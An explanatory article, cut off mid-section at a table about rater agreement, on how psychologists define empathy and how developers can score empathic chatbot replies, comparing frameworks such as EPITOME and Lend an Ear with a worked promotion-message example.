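# Empathy in chatbot replies: defining it, measuring it, and adapting emotional support to different users

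## What psychologists mean by empathy and emotional support

Empathy is, roughly, the ability to understand and share what another person is going through. The psychologist Edward Titchener coined the English word about a century ago from the German *Einfühlung*, as Cuff, Brown and colleagues recount in *Empathy* (2014), a review of its definitions. The word has since spread to psychotherapy, medicine, brain science, everyday talk and, lately, chatbot design. Modern chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn to write from large amounts of text. Many people tell chatbots about their distress, and developers would like the replies to be empathic. The requirements for an empathic reply depend on how developers define empathy.

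Suppose someone types: "Didn't get the promotion. I trained two of the people who did. I feel stupid for even applying." A reply could identify what hurts, which is losing to colleagues they had trained. It could match their mood with short, subdued sentences. It could show concern about how they will get through work tomorrow. It could say that anyone might feel foolish after applying and being turned down. Psychologists call this validation, and it doesn't require the chatbot to agree that the person was foolish or that the employer was unfair. Or the reply could offer to draft a request for feedback. Readers will disagree about which of these responses are empathic and which miss the point.

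### The components of empathy

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks and feels, and why. Psychologists propose that people do this by building a model of the other person's mind. They combine rough theories of how situations produce feelings (being overtaken by your own trainee is humiliating) with outward signs, here the word "stupid". The handbook chapter *Empathy* (Zaki and Ochsner, 2016) calls this mentalizing. It takes time and attention. Distracted or hurried people tend to assume that others know, believe and feel what they do, which suggests that people start from their own state of mind and correct for the difference only with effort. A friend who never cared about job titles and reads the message on a crowded train may well mistake the humiliation for mild disappointment.

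Affective empathy is feeling something of what the other person feels, through a process called resonance. When people watch someone in pain or disgust, their brain activity resembles what occurs when they have the experience themselves. They also copy expressions and postures and pick up moods, quickly and often without noticing. Most accounts also require the empathizer to know whose feeling it is. Without that knowledge, the process is called emotional contagion. For example, babies in their first week cry when they hear another baby crying, though not when they hear a recording of their own crying, but they probably don't understand the other baby's distress. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, takes this condition from the therapist Carl Rogers, who held that the listener senses the other's world "as if" it were their own. If the listener loses the "as if" quality,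 the result is identification rather than empathy.

Compassion is concern for another person's welfare and a wish to relieve their suffering. Cuff and colleagues use a distinction borrowed from earlier work, in which affective empathy is feeling *as* the other person does, while sympathy, and compassion with it, is feeling *for* them. When someone is humiliated, a friend with affective empathy feels some of the humiliation too, while a compassionate friend is worried and wants to help. Sharing and understanding someone's state often motivates people to help, but sharing it can also get in the way. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, a review of research on psychotherapists, describe a regulating process by which people soothe their own distress at another's pain, and only then have attention to spare for the other person.

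There is decent evidence that understanding other people's feelings and sharing them are separate abilities. Zaki and Ochsner report that autistic people often have difficulty mentalizing (inferring what others think and feel) but show ordinary distress and concern when someone suffers, whereas people with psychopathy often read others well but share little of what they read. People who admit to using others for personal gain are, if anything, better than average at judging them. In brain scans, the networks for understanding and sharing hardly overlap. Some of this separation comes from experiments that show volunteers isolated images of pain or ask them only for inferences from a written description. When volunteers watch videos of people telling their own stories, both networks are active together. Even so, a reply can get the user's situation exactly right without any concern behind it,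 or be warm but misread the situation.

### Why the definitions disagree

Cuff and colleagues collected 43 English-language definitions of empathy by following references from key articles, and found that they differ on eight points. Some definitions require the empathizer's emotion to match the other person's, while others require only that it suit the situation. Some treat empathy as a lasting trait, others as a passing state. They also disagree on whether empathy has to show in behaviour and on how sharply it separates self from other. On this last point, Jean Decety wrote with one colleague in 2006 of understanding others "without confusion between oneself and others", but with another in 2010 of "a minimal distinction between self and other".

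Definitions of empathy differ partly because researchers in different disciplines each studied a narrow part of a broad range of phenomena, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and all kept the same word. Therapists, for example, want a term for grasping a client's meaning, and neuroscientists one for shared neural activation. Empathy is also an abstraction, so no observation could show that one definition is the true one. Researchers could settle the question only by agreeing on a definition, and they have not done so.

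Psychologists disagree about whether empathy is one thing. Zaki and Ochsner treat mentalizing, sharing and the motive to help as components of a single construct. Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, argues that the name covers more than half a dozen phenomena, each a psychological state in its own right. This disagreement matters for scoring. Adding up marks for understanding, warmth and concern into one empathy total makes sense if they are parts of one thing, but if Batson is right, it is hard to say what the total measures.

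Researchers are inconsistent in how they measure empathy as well as in how they define it. In *Empathy present and future*, Hall and Schwartz (2019) examined definitions and measures used since 2001. In their summary of over 400 articles for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that some researchers defined empathy by one element, others by five or six, and some did not define it at all. Almost half the time, the measure did not fully match the definition.

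This can lead to two mistakes, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures capture the same thing because they have the same label. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives an example from personality research: two scales may both be labeled "orderliness" although one contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything." The jangle fallacy is assuming that two labels refer to different things when they refer to the same thing. The paper's example is using "grit" and "conscientiousness" as labels for one measure.

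Mark Davis, Sara Konrath, Fritz Breithaupt and colleagues have proposed a common vocabulary as a remedy. Their paper is forthcoming, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* gives an outline of it. They would keep "empathy" only as an umbrella, an "empathy universe", and have researchers make their claims in narrower terms. Those terms line up fairly well with the ones above, and with Zaki and Ochsner's, which shows how much jangle the field has been living with:

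| Term | What happens | Zaki and Ochsner | Davis, Konrath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | A person works out what another thinks and feels | Mentalizing | Perspective taking |
| Affective empathy | A person feels something of what another feels | Experience sharing | Vicarious affect |
| Compassion | A person is concerned and wants to relieve suffering | Prosocial motivation | Sympathy/compassion |

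The match is imperfect because, as Cuff and colleagues point out, taking someone's perspective is only one way to understand them. People also read faces or remember being in the same situation. A shared vocabulary doesn't establish which component matters in a reply, but it does make a claim checkable. Davis asks, "When you say AI provides empathy, what does that mean?" and then separates messages that show understanding from messages that show compassion.

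Jingle is probably the worse problem for chatbot research, because two studies of "empathic" replies can look comparable even when their rating instructions define empathy differently. Psychologists have also paid less attention to it. *Beyond redundancy* (2026) attributes this to the available tools, since standard statistics are good at detecting scales that duplicate each other, and researchers have concentrated on that problem. The mixture of definitions has already carried over into computing. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues tested language models adapted to one empathy task on tasks based on other theories of empathy, and found that the differences in definition significantly affected performance.

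Chatbot users, like experts, mean different things by "empathy". *Seven Empathy Myths* (Martingano, Konrath and colleagues, 2025) lists the belief that everyone means the same thing by it as the first myth. Hall, Schwartz and Duong (2020) tested this directly in *How do laypeople define empathy?* They analysed definitions that 99 people gave in their own words, and had samples of 191 and 351 people rate how well a list of behaviours and tendencies fitted their personal idea of empathy. The ratings fell into four groups: caring and helpful responses, reading other people accurately, taking their perspective, and becoming anxious in emotional situations. Perspective taking came up most often in the free descriptions. Nobody mentioned anxiety, although researchers commonly count it as part of empathy. In their account for SPSP, the same researchers add that a sizeable minority meant connecting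 and bonding with people, which published studies seldom mention. Accurate reading and perspective taking were strongly linked, but otherwise endorsing one meaning did little to predict whether someone endorsed another. The participants were students and online recruits, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the range of meanings is a problem for anyone who plans to ask users how empathic a reply was without explaining the term.

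### Empathizer, message and recipient

Researchers have to choose where to look for empathy as well as which component to look for. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides an empathic exchange into phases, a scheme that still organises much of the research on therapy. A listener attends closely to someone who is expressing something, and that person's experience becomes vivid in the listener's mind. The listener then shows this in words or gestures, and finally the other person takes it in and feels understood. Researchers can therefore look for empathy in the empathizer, the message or the recipient. Expressed empathy is the understanding and concern that the wording of a message shows, whatever its writer feels. Perceived empathy is how far the recipient feels understood and cared for.

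Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds, which Barrett-Lennard calls slippage. A therapist may understand a client perfectly but say nothing, either to avoid interrupting or because the hour runs out. A client may misunderstand a well-judged remark. Scores from the different phases should therefore agree only loosely, and they do. Clients' ratings of a therapist usually correlate weakly with both outside judges' ratings and the therapist's own. Barrett-Lennard does not attribute this to bad scales, since each is reliable on its own, and would distrust a study that found a very close match.

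In psychotherapy, recipients' ratings of empathy seem to predict outcome slightly better than other people's ratings do. Elliott and colleagues pooled 59 samples with 3,599 clients and correlated empathy with how well therapy went (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Clients' ratings of empathy correlated .32 with outcome, observers' ratings .25 and therapists' own .20, though the gap between clients and observers was not statistically significant. Therapists' accuracy in predicting how clients would describe themselves correlated only .08 with outcome, but that figure rests on just five results. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated the analysis with 82 samples and 6,138 clients. It put the overall correlation at .28 and again found accuracy the poorest predictor. These correlations don't prove that feeling understood makes people better.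 Clients who are improving may come to think well of their therapist, and clients who rate a therapist as empathic also tend to rate that therapist as warm and genuine.

The wording of a message is the easiest part of empathy to collect, but it is an uncertain guide to the other parts. Therapists often use empathic reflections, in which they tell clients what they have understood. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott and colleagues, 2023) concludes that whether these reflections help depends on their timing, their delivery and how well they are adjusted to the client. Barrett-Lennard does not count a technically correct restatement as empathy unless an inner response lies behind it. Patients may be less strict. In the interviews for *Patient and Practitioner Perspectives on the Definition and Measurement of Therapeutic Empathy*, both patients and practitioners insisted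 that concern has to show, and one patient said "It's about acting like they care". Whether words from a system that feels nothing can count as empathy is a separate dispute.

Most standard questionnaires measure empathy in the empathizer. The best known, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, asks people to describe themselves on four scales: perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress, and fantasy (the tendency to imagine oneself in the lives of fictional characters). Davis (1983) found that the four relate differently to traits such as shyness and self-esteem, which supports measuring them separately. Self-description has limits even for humans. *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life* surveyed 246 US adults as they went about their days. They reported about nine opportunities to empathize per day, and these opportunities were associated with helpful behaviour, whereas scores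 on trait questionnaires were not.

The difficulty is worse with an LLM. It can fill in the index, but its answers are more text like the text it learned from people, and no independent evidence shows that an item about being upset by others' misfortunes refers to anything in the system. A high score also wouldn't show how it replies to the person who missed the promotion. Questionnaires for the recipient transfer better. Barrett-Lennard's Relationship Inventory has one form for the therapist and another for the client, and *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role-Play Interaction* gives the sample item "My therapist usually sensed or realized what I was feeling". A chatbot user could answer this if "therapist" were changed to "chatbot". The wording would still imply that something did the sensing, so the item measures only perceived empathy.

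### Emotional and practical support

Support, as distinct from empathy, is what one person provides to another. Emotional support, such as comfort, reassurance or listening, helps with the feeling, while practical support, such as advice, information or action, helps with the problem. For the writer who missed the promotion, emotional support might be a few sentences about the embarrassment and a question about what the day was like. Practical support could be an explanation of how promotion panels usually work, or a draft email to the manager.

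Both practical and emotional support can express empathy. A draft email that spares the user from having to plead shows a good grasp of why the evening was humiliating, while a stock "I'm so sorry to hear that" shows almost none. Barrett-Lennard similarly argues that a person can express empathy without restating any feelings, by offering exactly the opportunity that the other person can use. Advice on how to calm down before work tomorrow is both kinds of support, since it is practical in form but aims to change how the person feels. Guessing from a short message which kind of help someone wants at that moment is harder than distinguishing the two in theory.

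### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Surveys often combine the two kinds of support and count different groups, so their figures do not match exactly. Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) show that 49% of US adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The Association for Psychological Science reports that nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents use them for socioemotional support or mental health advice. A later report by Gotkine (2026), *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, puts the adolescent figure at almost one in five. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026), Gawel reports that nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as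 have almost half of those in severe psychological distress. In a Washington Post and Elon University survey, described by Kim (2026) in the Korean article *I Like You Better Than People*, 27% of respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, and half of those said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. Yet Yam (2026) found in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help, with differences by age and race.

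## Deciding what counts as empathy in a chatbot's reply

Developers have to define empathy before anyone can score a chatbot's replies for it. Psychology has three candidate definitions: an inner process in whoever or whatever writes the reply, expressed empathy in the wording, or perceived empathy in the reader. The choice determines where developers have to look for evidence, and each definition brings obligations that are easy to overlook.

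The inner definition depends on what happens inside the model, which a transcript can't show. Some components of inner empathy are harder to test than others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) collects definitions from several disciplines. One of the strictest holds that A empathizes with B only if A is consciously aware of B's state, is consciously aware of what that state feels like, and on that basis is aware of how B feels. Nobody knows how to check whether a language model is consciously aware of what a state feels like. Cognitive empathy is easier to test. In the Sally-Anne task, a standard test in child psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires keeping track of what she saw and therefore believes, but not what she feels. Many artificial-empathy systems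 would fail, because they read an emotion from a face on video and choose a matching response, with no record of what the person has seen or knows. A developer could therefore use tests to support a claim that a chatbot has the understanding part of inner empathy, without claiming that it feels anything.

Expressed empathy is scored from the text alone, so a reply gets the same mark whether a nurse or a chatbot wrote it, and whoever receives it. That makes scoring easy and repeatable. But the developer has to decide in advance which kinds of wording count as empathetic, and some users would reject some of those judgements, for example that unsolicited advice is a fault.

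Perceived empathy is judged by the recipient. Schaich Borg and Read quote a writer on therapeutic empathy who holds that "the sole judge of empathy is the receiver". A developer who agrees has to accept that a reply can be empathic for one user and not for another, and that its empathy can change without any change in wording. People found identical replies more supportive when they believed a human had written them, according to BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), which describes nine studies with over 6,000 participants. The developer also has to ask the actual recipient, because onlookers who guess how a recipient would feel have only the text to go on, and their answers are closer to ratings of expressed empathy.

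### Whether a system without feelings can be empathic

Some researchers think that only the inner definition describes real empathy, and that chatbots therefore cannot be empathic. Perry (2023) argues this in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, largely on the grounds that human empathy takes effort and is a choice. The Association for Psychological Science explains that a friend who sits through a difficult conversation gives it time, attention and emotional energy that could have gone elsewhere, while a chatbot gives up nothing and would have answered anyone. On this view, a friend's evening gives the person who missed the promotion evidence that they matter to somebody, which three kind sentences from a chatbot cannot do, however well they fit.

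Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, makes a related distinction between "thin" and "thick" empathy. Roughly, thin empathy is the supportive wording alone, while thick empathy includes what the empathizer puts into the exchange and the relationship it belongs to. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas, told the Association that the relationship matters because empathy between people builds ties, so someone who receives help today knows whom to turn to next time. With a chatbot, support goes only to the user.

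Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that AI can't replace human empathy in healthcare. In Schaich Borg and Read's summary of this line of thought, patients need to sense that the people treating them understand and respect their experience, and want to help because their well-being matters in itself. Parts of empathy may be unconscious, but on this view conveying genuine care takes conscious attention. If so, a system without consciousness could produce the same benefit only by leaving the patient with a false belief.

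The argument from feeling excludes any system that has no feelings, but it would include a machine that turned out to be conscious. The argument from effort would exclude even a conscious machine if attending to someone took it no effort. It also seems to exclude some people, such as an experienced nurse who finds it easy to reassure a frightened patient. Perhaps effort matters mainly as evidence of concern. People can't observe each other's concern directly, so they infer it from effort, and a message that took no effort to send is poor evidence. On that reading, the nurse is still empathic, and the problem with the chatbot's effortless reply is that there is no concern behind it.

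In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) discuss "expressions of empathy" rather than whether language models are or could be empathic. They argue that such expressions can make people feel understood and cared for, that more of this would improve human welfare, and that a source which supplies it is therefore worth developing. They add that knowing that the source is an AI need not spoil the effect, since people become absorbed in television characters they know are fictional. People also disclose more to virtual agents than to other people, because they worry less about being judged. Some of the evidence is slight, since the claims that ChatGPT doesn't tire of empathizing and doesn't favour its own group come from the researchers' own prompting of an early version.

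Their support has conditions. They consider it dishonest to deploy such a system without telling users what it is, and they worry that people who get used to tireless sympathy will find human sympathy grudging. They also point out that unconditional empathy can validate someone's wish to exploit a partner. They grant that people may feel most cared for when they feel uniquely important, as if someone had willingly made an effort for them, but call this an open empirical question. Crockett and Inzlicht have since debated the matter in the podcast episode *What's Wrong with AI?*

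Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Perry and Crockett ask what empathy is and what people value in it, while Inzlicht and colleagues ask whether expressions of empathy help. A chatbot's reply could fail Perry's test and still help someone get to sleep. The two sides' factual disagreement is about how much of the benefit remains once the recipient knows that nobody made an effort, and whether this differs between a bad day at work and a terminal diagnosis.

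Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth, offers an explanation of how a chatbot can produce good wording without feeling. When hundreds of visitors to a livestock fair guessed the weight of a cow in 1906, their average was remarkably close because individual errors cancelled out. On this account, a language model similarly combines the ways countless people have consoled one another, and the result lacks the clumsiness of any single attempt. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," Thornton told the Association. The people whose words the model learned from felt real concern, but for others rather than for this user.

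Schaich Borg and Read propose that the capabilities an empathic AI needs should depend on its use. They list 17 capabilities that at least one definition of empathy requires, including knowing the other person's beliefs, having feelings of one's own, being conscious of the other's state and having the intended effect. They then match these to three medical systems. Only four are firm requirements for a program that answers written medical questions: a model of the world to draw inferences from, appropriate action, a good effect on the patient and success in conveying what it has understood. An AI care provider, meant to make patients feel truly cared for, needs fourteen, including feelings and conscious awareness. This doesn't settle the dispute over whether empathy requires feelings, because the example assumes that the care provider needs them. But developers can avoid the dispute in many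 cases. A chatbot that helps someone draft a difficult email doesn't need an inner life, as long as it doesn't claim to have one. Schaich Borg and Read suggest a label, like the nutrition label on food, to tell users which of the capabilities a system has.

### When people feel empathy and don't show it

Comparisons of human and machine empathy often assume that people who feel empathy will show it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 968 US adults in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. Each participant filled in two short questionnaires about how empathic they were, then held three four-minute text conversations with an LLM that played someone in trouble. The troubles included a lost job, a missed promotion, and a relative's cancer diagnosis or death. A second LLM scored the participant's side of each conversation on six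 behaviours, three helpful and three unhelpful.

The questionnaires accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in the scores. Participants also rated themselves after each conversation, and 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", whereas the judge found this in 9%. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. Self-ratings accounted for less than 3% of the variation in scores on every measure. Generous marking alone would not explain this, because better communicators would still have rated themselves higher. Kumar and colleagues call this the silent empathy effect, in which people experience empathy but struggle to express it.

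The finding has weaknesses. "Felt" empathy was self-reported, and participants may have felt less for a program than they would for a friend. The judge also rewarded paraphrase, validation and questions, so anyone who showed concern in another way would be counted as not expressing empathy. Advice, dismissals and talk about oneself made up 22% of what participants wrote, and the researchers note that advice often comes from a sincere desire to help.

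Silent empathy is awkward for people who say that empathy requires feeling, but it doesn't refute them, because they need to claim only that feeling is necessary, not that it is enough. Silent empathy does make one familiar comparison unfair. People who compare a chatbot with a caring friend tend to imagine a friend who also finds the right words, but many caring friends will write something like "You just need to move on."

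The result mostly favors Inzlicht and colleagues. If finding the words is a separate skill from having the feeling, a system could have the skill alone and supply something that well-meaning people often fail to deliver. But the same experiment also supports their opponents. Some participants received written feedback from an LLM coach between conversations, and 21.6% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who got no coaching. The coach taught wording and did not try to change what anyone felt. If a few minutes of feedback can raise the score, a recipient can learn very little from a high score about whether anyone cares, which is what Perry thinks people want to know. Kumar and colleagues add that recipients tend to be lenient, and that noticing an intention to comfort may be enough to make them feel heard. A friend's clumsy message may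 therefore do more good than its wording would suggest, at least when the recipient can tell that the friend meant to comfort them.

### Turning a definition into questions

A developer who settles on expressed or perceived empathy still needs questions that a rater can answer. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, compares four frameworks, each with its own set of questions. The frameworks differ in how finely they divide empathy, and they treat advice in three different ways.

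| Framework | Scale | What raters judge | Treatment of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1 to 5 | Understanding of the person's feelings; relevance; fluency | No question about it |
| EPITOME | 0 to 2 | Emotional reactions; interpretations; explorations | No question about it |
| Perceived Empathy | 1 to 7 | Whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support; practical support; effort | A form of support |
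| Lend an Ear | 1 to 5 | Validating emotions; encouraging the person to say more; showing understanding by paraphrase; unsolicited advice; turning to oneself; dismissing emotions | A fault if nobody asked for it |

Empathetic Dialogues includes 24,850 conversations in which one crowdworker described an emotional situation to another. Raters answer three questions about a chatbot's responses, and only one concerns empathy: whether the responses showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings. The other two cover relevance and fluency, which matter in any chatbot. A rater who takes the empathy question literally will give the same mark to a cold reply and a warm one, as long as both identify the feeling.

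EPITOME, which researchers built for online mental health forums, divides expressed empathy into three parts and scores each as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). Emotional reactions are signs of warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations convey an understanding of what the person feels and has been through. Explorations are attempts to find out more, which people make when they don't yet understand. Emotional reactions correspond fairly well to compassion, and interpretations to cognitive empathy.

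Perceived Empathy has nine items. Six cover feelings the reply might produce in the person who wrote the message, two cover emotional and practical support, and one rates how much effort the responder put in. Despite the name, third parties rate these items by estimating how the other person would feel, although recipients in the study behind the framework also reported how heard they felt. The effort item brings Perry's concern into the scoring, but it measures only an impression of effort, which a chatbot can create by writing at length.

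The nine items also overlap heavily. In their 2025 comparison, Kumar and colleagues found that eight of the nine had a variance inflation factor above 10 when experts applied them. This means that the other items predicted more than 90% of the variation in each of those eight. Adding up the nine items therefore largely counts the same impression several times.

The six behaviours in the silent empathy experiment come from Lend an Ear. The total score is the sum of the three helpful behaviours minus the sum of the three unhelpful ones, so it runs from −12 to 12. Lend an Ear draws partly on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding scheme for motivational interviewing that lists advising with permission as good practice and advising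 without permission as a lapse. Lend an Ear also marks down advice given without permission, but it has no item that rewards good advice.

### Two replies under the four frameworks

An invented example using the promotion message shows how much these choices matter. The sender trained two of the successful candidates and feels stupid for even applying.

A listening reply might be, "I'm so sorry. You trained two of these people, and now they've moved up ahead of you. Of course that hurts, and I can see why you'd feel foolish for trying. What has been the worst part of today?"

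A planning reply might read: "I'm so sorry. It's humiliating to watch people you trained get promoted ahead of you. It wasn't stupid to apply, because your bosses trusted you to train the people they chose. You could ask your manager this week what decided it. I've drafted an email below so you don't have to write one tonight."

One plausible set of marks looks like this:

| Scoring rule | Listening reply | Planning reply | Higher score |
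|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues, empathy question (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| EPITOME, three parts added (0 to 6) | 6 | 4 | Listening |
| Perceived Empathy, six feeling items added (6 to 42) | 35 | 34 | Listening, barely |
| Perceived Empathy, all nine items added (9 to 63) | 46 | 52 | Planning |
| Lend an Ear total (−12 to 12) | 11 | 1 | Listening |

Both replies name what hurts, so the single question in Empathetic Dialogues doesn't distinguish them. EPITOME gives both full marks for emotional reactions and interpretations, but the planning reply loses two points because it contains no question. The email doesn't affect its score because no EPITOME question covers advice.

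Which reply scores higher on Perceived Empathy depends on which items the developer adds up. The two replies score almost the same on the six feeling items. The other three items favour the planning reply overall. It scores 7 for practical support and 6 for effort, compared with 1 and 4 for the listening reply, and only one point lower for emotional support. A paper that reported only "a higher perceived empathy score" could mean either result.

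Lend an Ear produces the widest gap. The listening reply gets 14 for the helpful behaviours and the minimum of 3 for the unhelpful ones, while the planning reply gets 9 and 8. Most of the planning reply's penalty comes from a 5 for unsolicited advice, and it loses another point over the sentence "It wasn't stupid to apply." A rater using Lend an Ear could fairly mark that sentence as a mild dismissal because it contradicts a feeling the person has just described, though a rater using Perceived Empathy could credit it with making the person feel affirmed.

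If the message had ended with "What do I do now?", the planning reply's advice would no longer be unsolicited, and its Lend an Ear total would rise from 1 to 5. The listening reply would still score 11, even though it would ignore the question. Of the four frameworks, only Empathetic Dialogues has an item that would clearly cover this problem, its relevance question, which isn't meant to measure empathy.

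Some evidence suggests that the Lend an Ear ranking matches public taste. In a 2026 study, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 people to pick the more empathic of two conversations from the experiment. They chose the one with the higher score 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten, which is the gap between the two invented replies. But they were onlookers judging empathy, and someone who had to meet their manager at nine the next morning might choose differently.

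All these marks depend on raters reading the questions as intended. Even experts agree well on some questions, such as whether a reply asks for more detail, but poorly on others, such as whether it shows understanding.

### When the measure doesn't match the definition

Researchers in language technology often define empathy in one way and measure it in another, a problem Hall and Schwartz also found in psychology. For *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers on empathy, added some from elsewhere, and coded 48 of them by how they described and scored empathy.

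In 28 of the 48 papers, the description of empathy was vague or missing. Eight did not describe it at all, ten left readers to infer its meaning from the task, and ten used wording that blurred it with sympathy or with recognising emotions. To score empathy, nineteen papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, and only eight used several items that covered both emotional and cognitive empathy.

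Papers that defined empathy carefully often didn't measure everything in their definition. Of the seventeen papers that gave an explicit definition based on theory, six scored only emotional empathy, and only five used several items for both emotional and cognitive empathy. A reader who relied on the introduction to one of those six would think its system had passed a test of understanding, when raters had checked only whether its tone suited the user's mood. The review covers work from before ChatGPT, mostly from one archive, so the proportions may have changed.

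Lahnala and colleagues also point to empathic accuracy, which, to their knowledge, the field had never measured. Psychologists measure it by asking people what they were thinking and feeling and comparing the answers with an observer's inferences. For a chatbot, this would mean asking the person who missed the promotion whether "humiliating" was the right word. The method suits a developer who cares about understanding, though this kind of accuracy has only weakly predicted how well psychotherapy goes.

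Mismatched definitions also cause trouble when a team reuses a model that someone else trained to detect empathy, which is tempting because labelled conversations are scarce and expensive. *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, a 2025 paper by Lahnala and colleagues, tested the effects of such reuse on 18 tasks from nine English-language datasets. Some tasks involved predicting EPITOME scores, and others involved predicting the emotion behind a conversation or the concern that readers reported after a news story. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the first task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second.

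Training a model on one task before another rarely produced statistically significant gains, and losses were much more common. When a model trained only to predict empathy ratings for condolences on Reddit, its predictions correlated .43 with the human ratings. When it first learned to classify the questions people ask in emotional conversations, the correlation fell to .25. Understanding, warmth and curiosity may all belong to empathy, but learning to recognize one didn't help a model recognize another, even within a single framework. On EPITOME's interpretations (understanding), a model scored .63 out of 1 without earlier training, and .56 if it had first learned either emotional reactions (warmth) or explorations (curiosity).

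To find out what drove the changes, two of the researchers graded every task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was, how directly its labels followed from that definition, and how likely its setting was to bring out empathy. The condolence task shows why the first two need separate grades. Its theory names six aspects of someone's situation that an observer can appraise, such as how unpleasant it is and who is responsible, but its annotators reduced all six to one number. Both graders gave it 5 for the definition and 2 for the labels.

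The researchers then built a statistical model to predict the change in performance for each pair of tasks, and shuffled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the grades for detail of definition reduced R² by .40, and shuffling those for the link between definition and labels reduced it by .29. The source of the data and the type of text mattered somewhat less (.23 and .18). Similarity between the two datasets' texts made almost no difference (.001), although earlier work on other language tasks had found it a useful guide. A team that borrows an empathy detector because it was built on similar-sounding conversations is therefore using a poor guide to how well it will perform.

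The experiment doesn't prove that better definitions produce better models. Tasks whose labels named specific components of empathy did the least damage and brought the most gains, but the paper concedes that compelling evidence of a benefit "is yet to be shown". The researchers assigned the grades themselves, and RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. An LLM judge can switch definitions with new instructions and no retraining, but the instructions have to include the definition. If they ask only for "empathy, from 1 to 5", the scores will depend on the judge's own definition, which nobody will know.

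Lahnala and colleagues suggest asking whether a narrower target than "empathy" would better serve the system's purpose. A developer who wants replies to acknowledge the user's feelings before offering a plan, and to offer a plan only when the user wants one, can ask raters about those two things without using the word "empathy".

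## Choosing who rates the replies and checking that they agree

A chatbot's reply can be rated by the user who received it, members of the public who read it afterwards, trained experts, an LLM judge (a language model that scores replies from written instructions) or an older automatic detector, which learned from replies that people had labelled. These raters often disagree about the same reply, partly because of error and partly because they have different information.

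Concannon and Tomalin (2023), in *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems*, group measures of empathy by who gives the rating: the empathizer (first person), the other participant (second person) or an observer (third person). They see little value in having chatbots rate themselves, which leaves users and observers as raters.

### What each rater knows

The person who missed the promotion knows whether they have already asked for feedback and whether they wanted advice at all. Nobody else can check a reply against those facts unless the user has written them down. But one user's ratings are hard to compare with another's, because each user rates only their own conversation, and Concannon and Tomalin point out that sending a chatbot the same message again usually produces a different reply. If one user gives a 2 and another a 5, the developer can't tell whether the second reply was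 better or the second user was more generous.

Observers have only the transcript, but any number of them can score the same one, so a developer can measure how far they agree.

| Rater | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own feelings, history and unspoken wishes | A standard shared with other users |
| Lay observer | The transcript and the rating questions | The user's wishes; training in what to look for |
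| Trained expert | The transcript, the questions and professional knowledge | The user's wishes |
| LLM judge | The transcript, the instructions and any scored examples | The user's wishes; any definition missing from the instructions |
| Older detector | The wording, sometimes one sentence at a time | The user's wishes; most of the context; experience of text unlike its training data |

Some developers have used automatic statistics instead of raters. Microsoft's developers, for example, counted the active users of XiaoIce, a chatbot they call empathetic, and the number of turns in each conversation. Concannon and Tomalin object that people may play a computer game all day without the game being empathic in any sense. Other teams use BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a reply shares with one a person wrote, or perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. These statistics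 correlate only weakly with human judgements of dialogue. Two excellent replies to the promotion message might share almost no phrases.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The obvious way to compare two raters is to count how often they give the same answer. This is misleading when most replies get the same verdict. Suppose two raters each read 100 replies and call 90 of them empathic:

| | B: empathic | B: not empathic | Total |
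|---|---|---|---|
| **A: empathic** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A: not empathic** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

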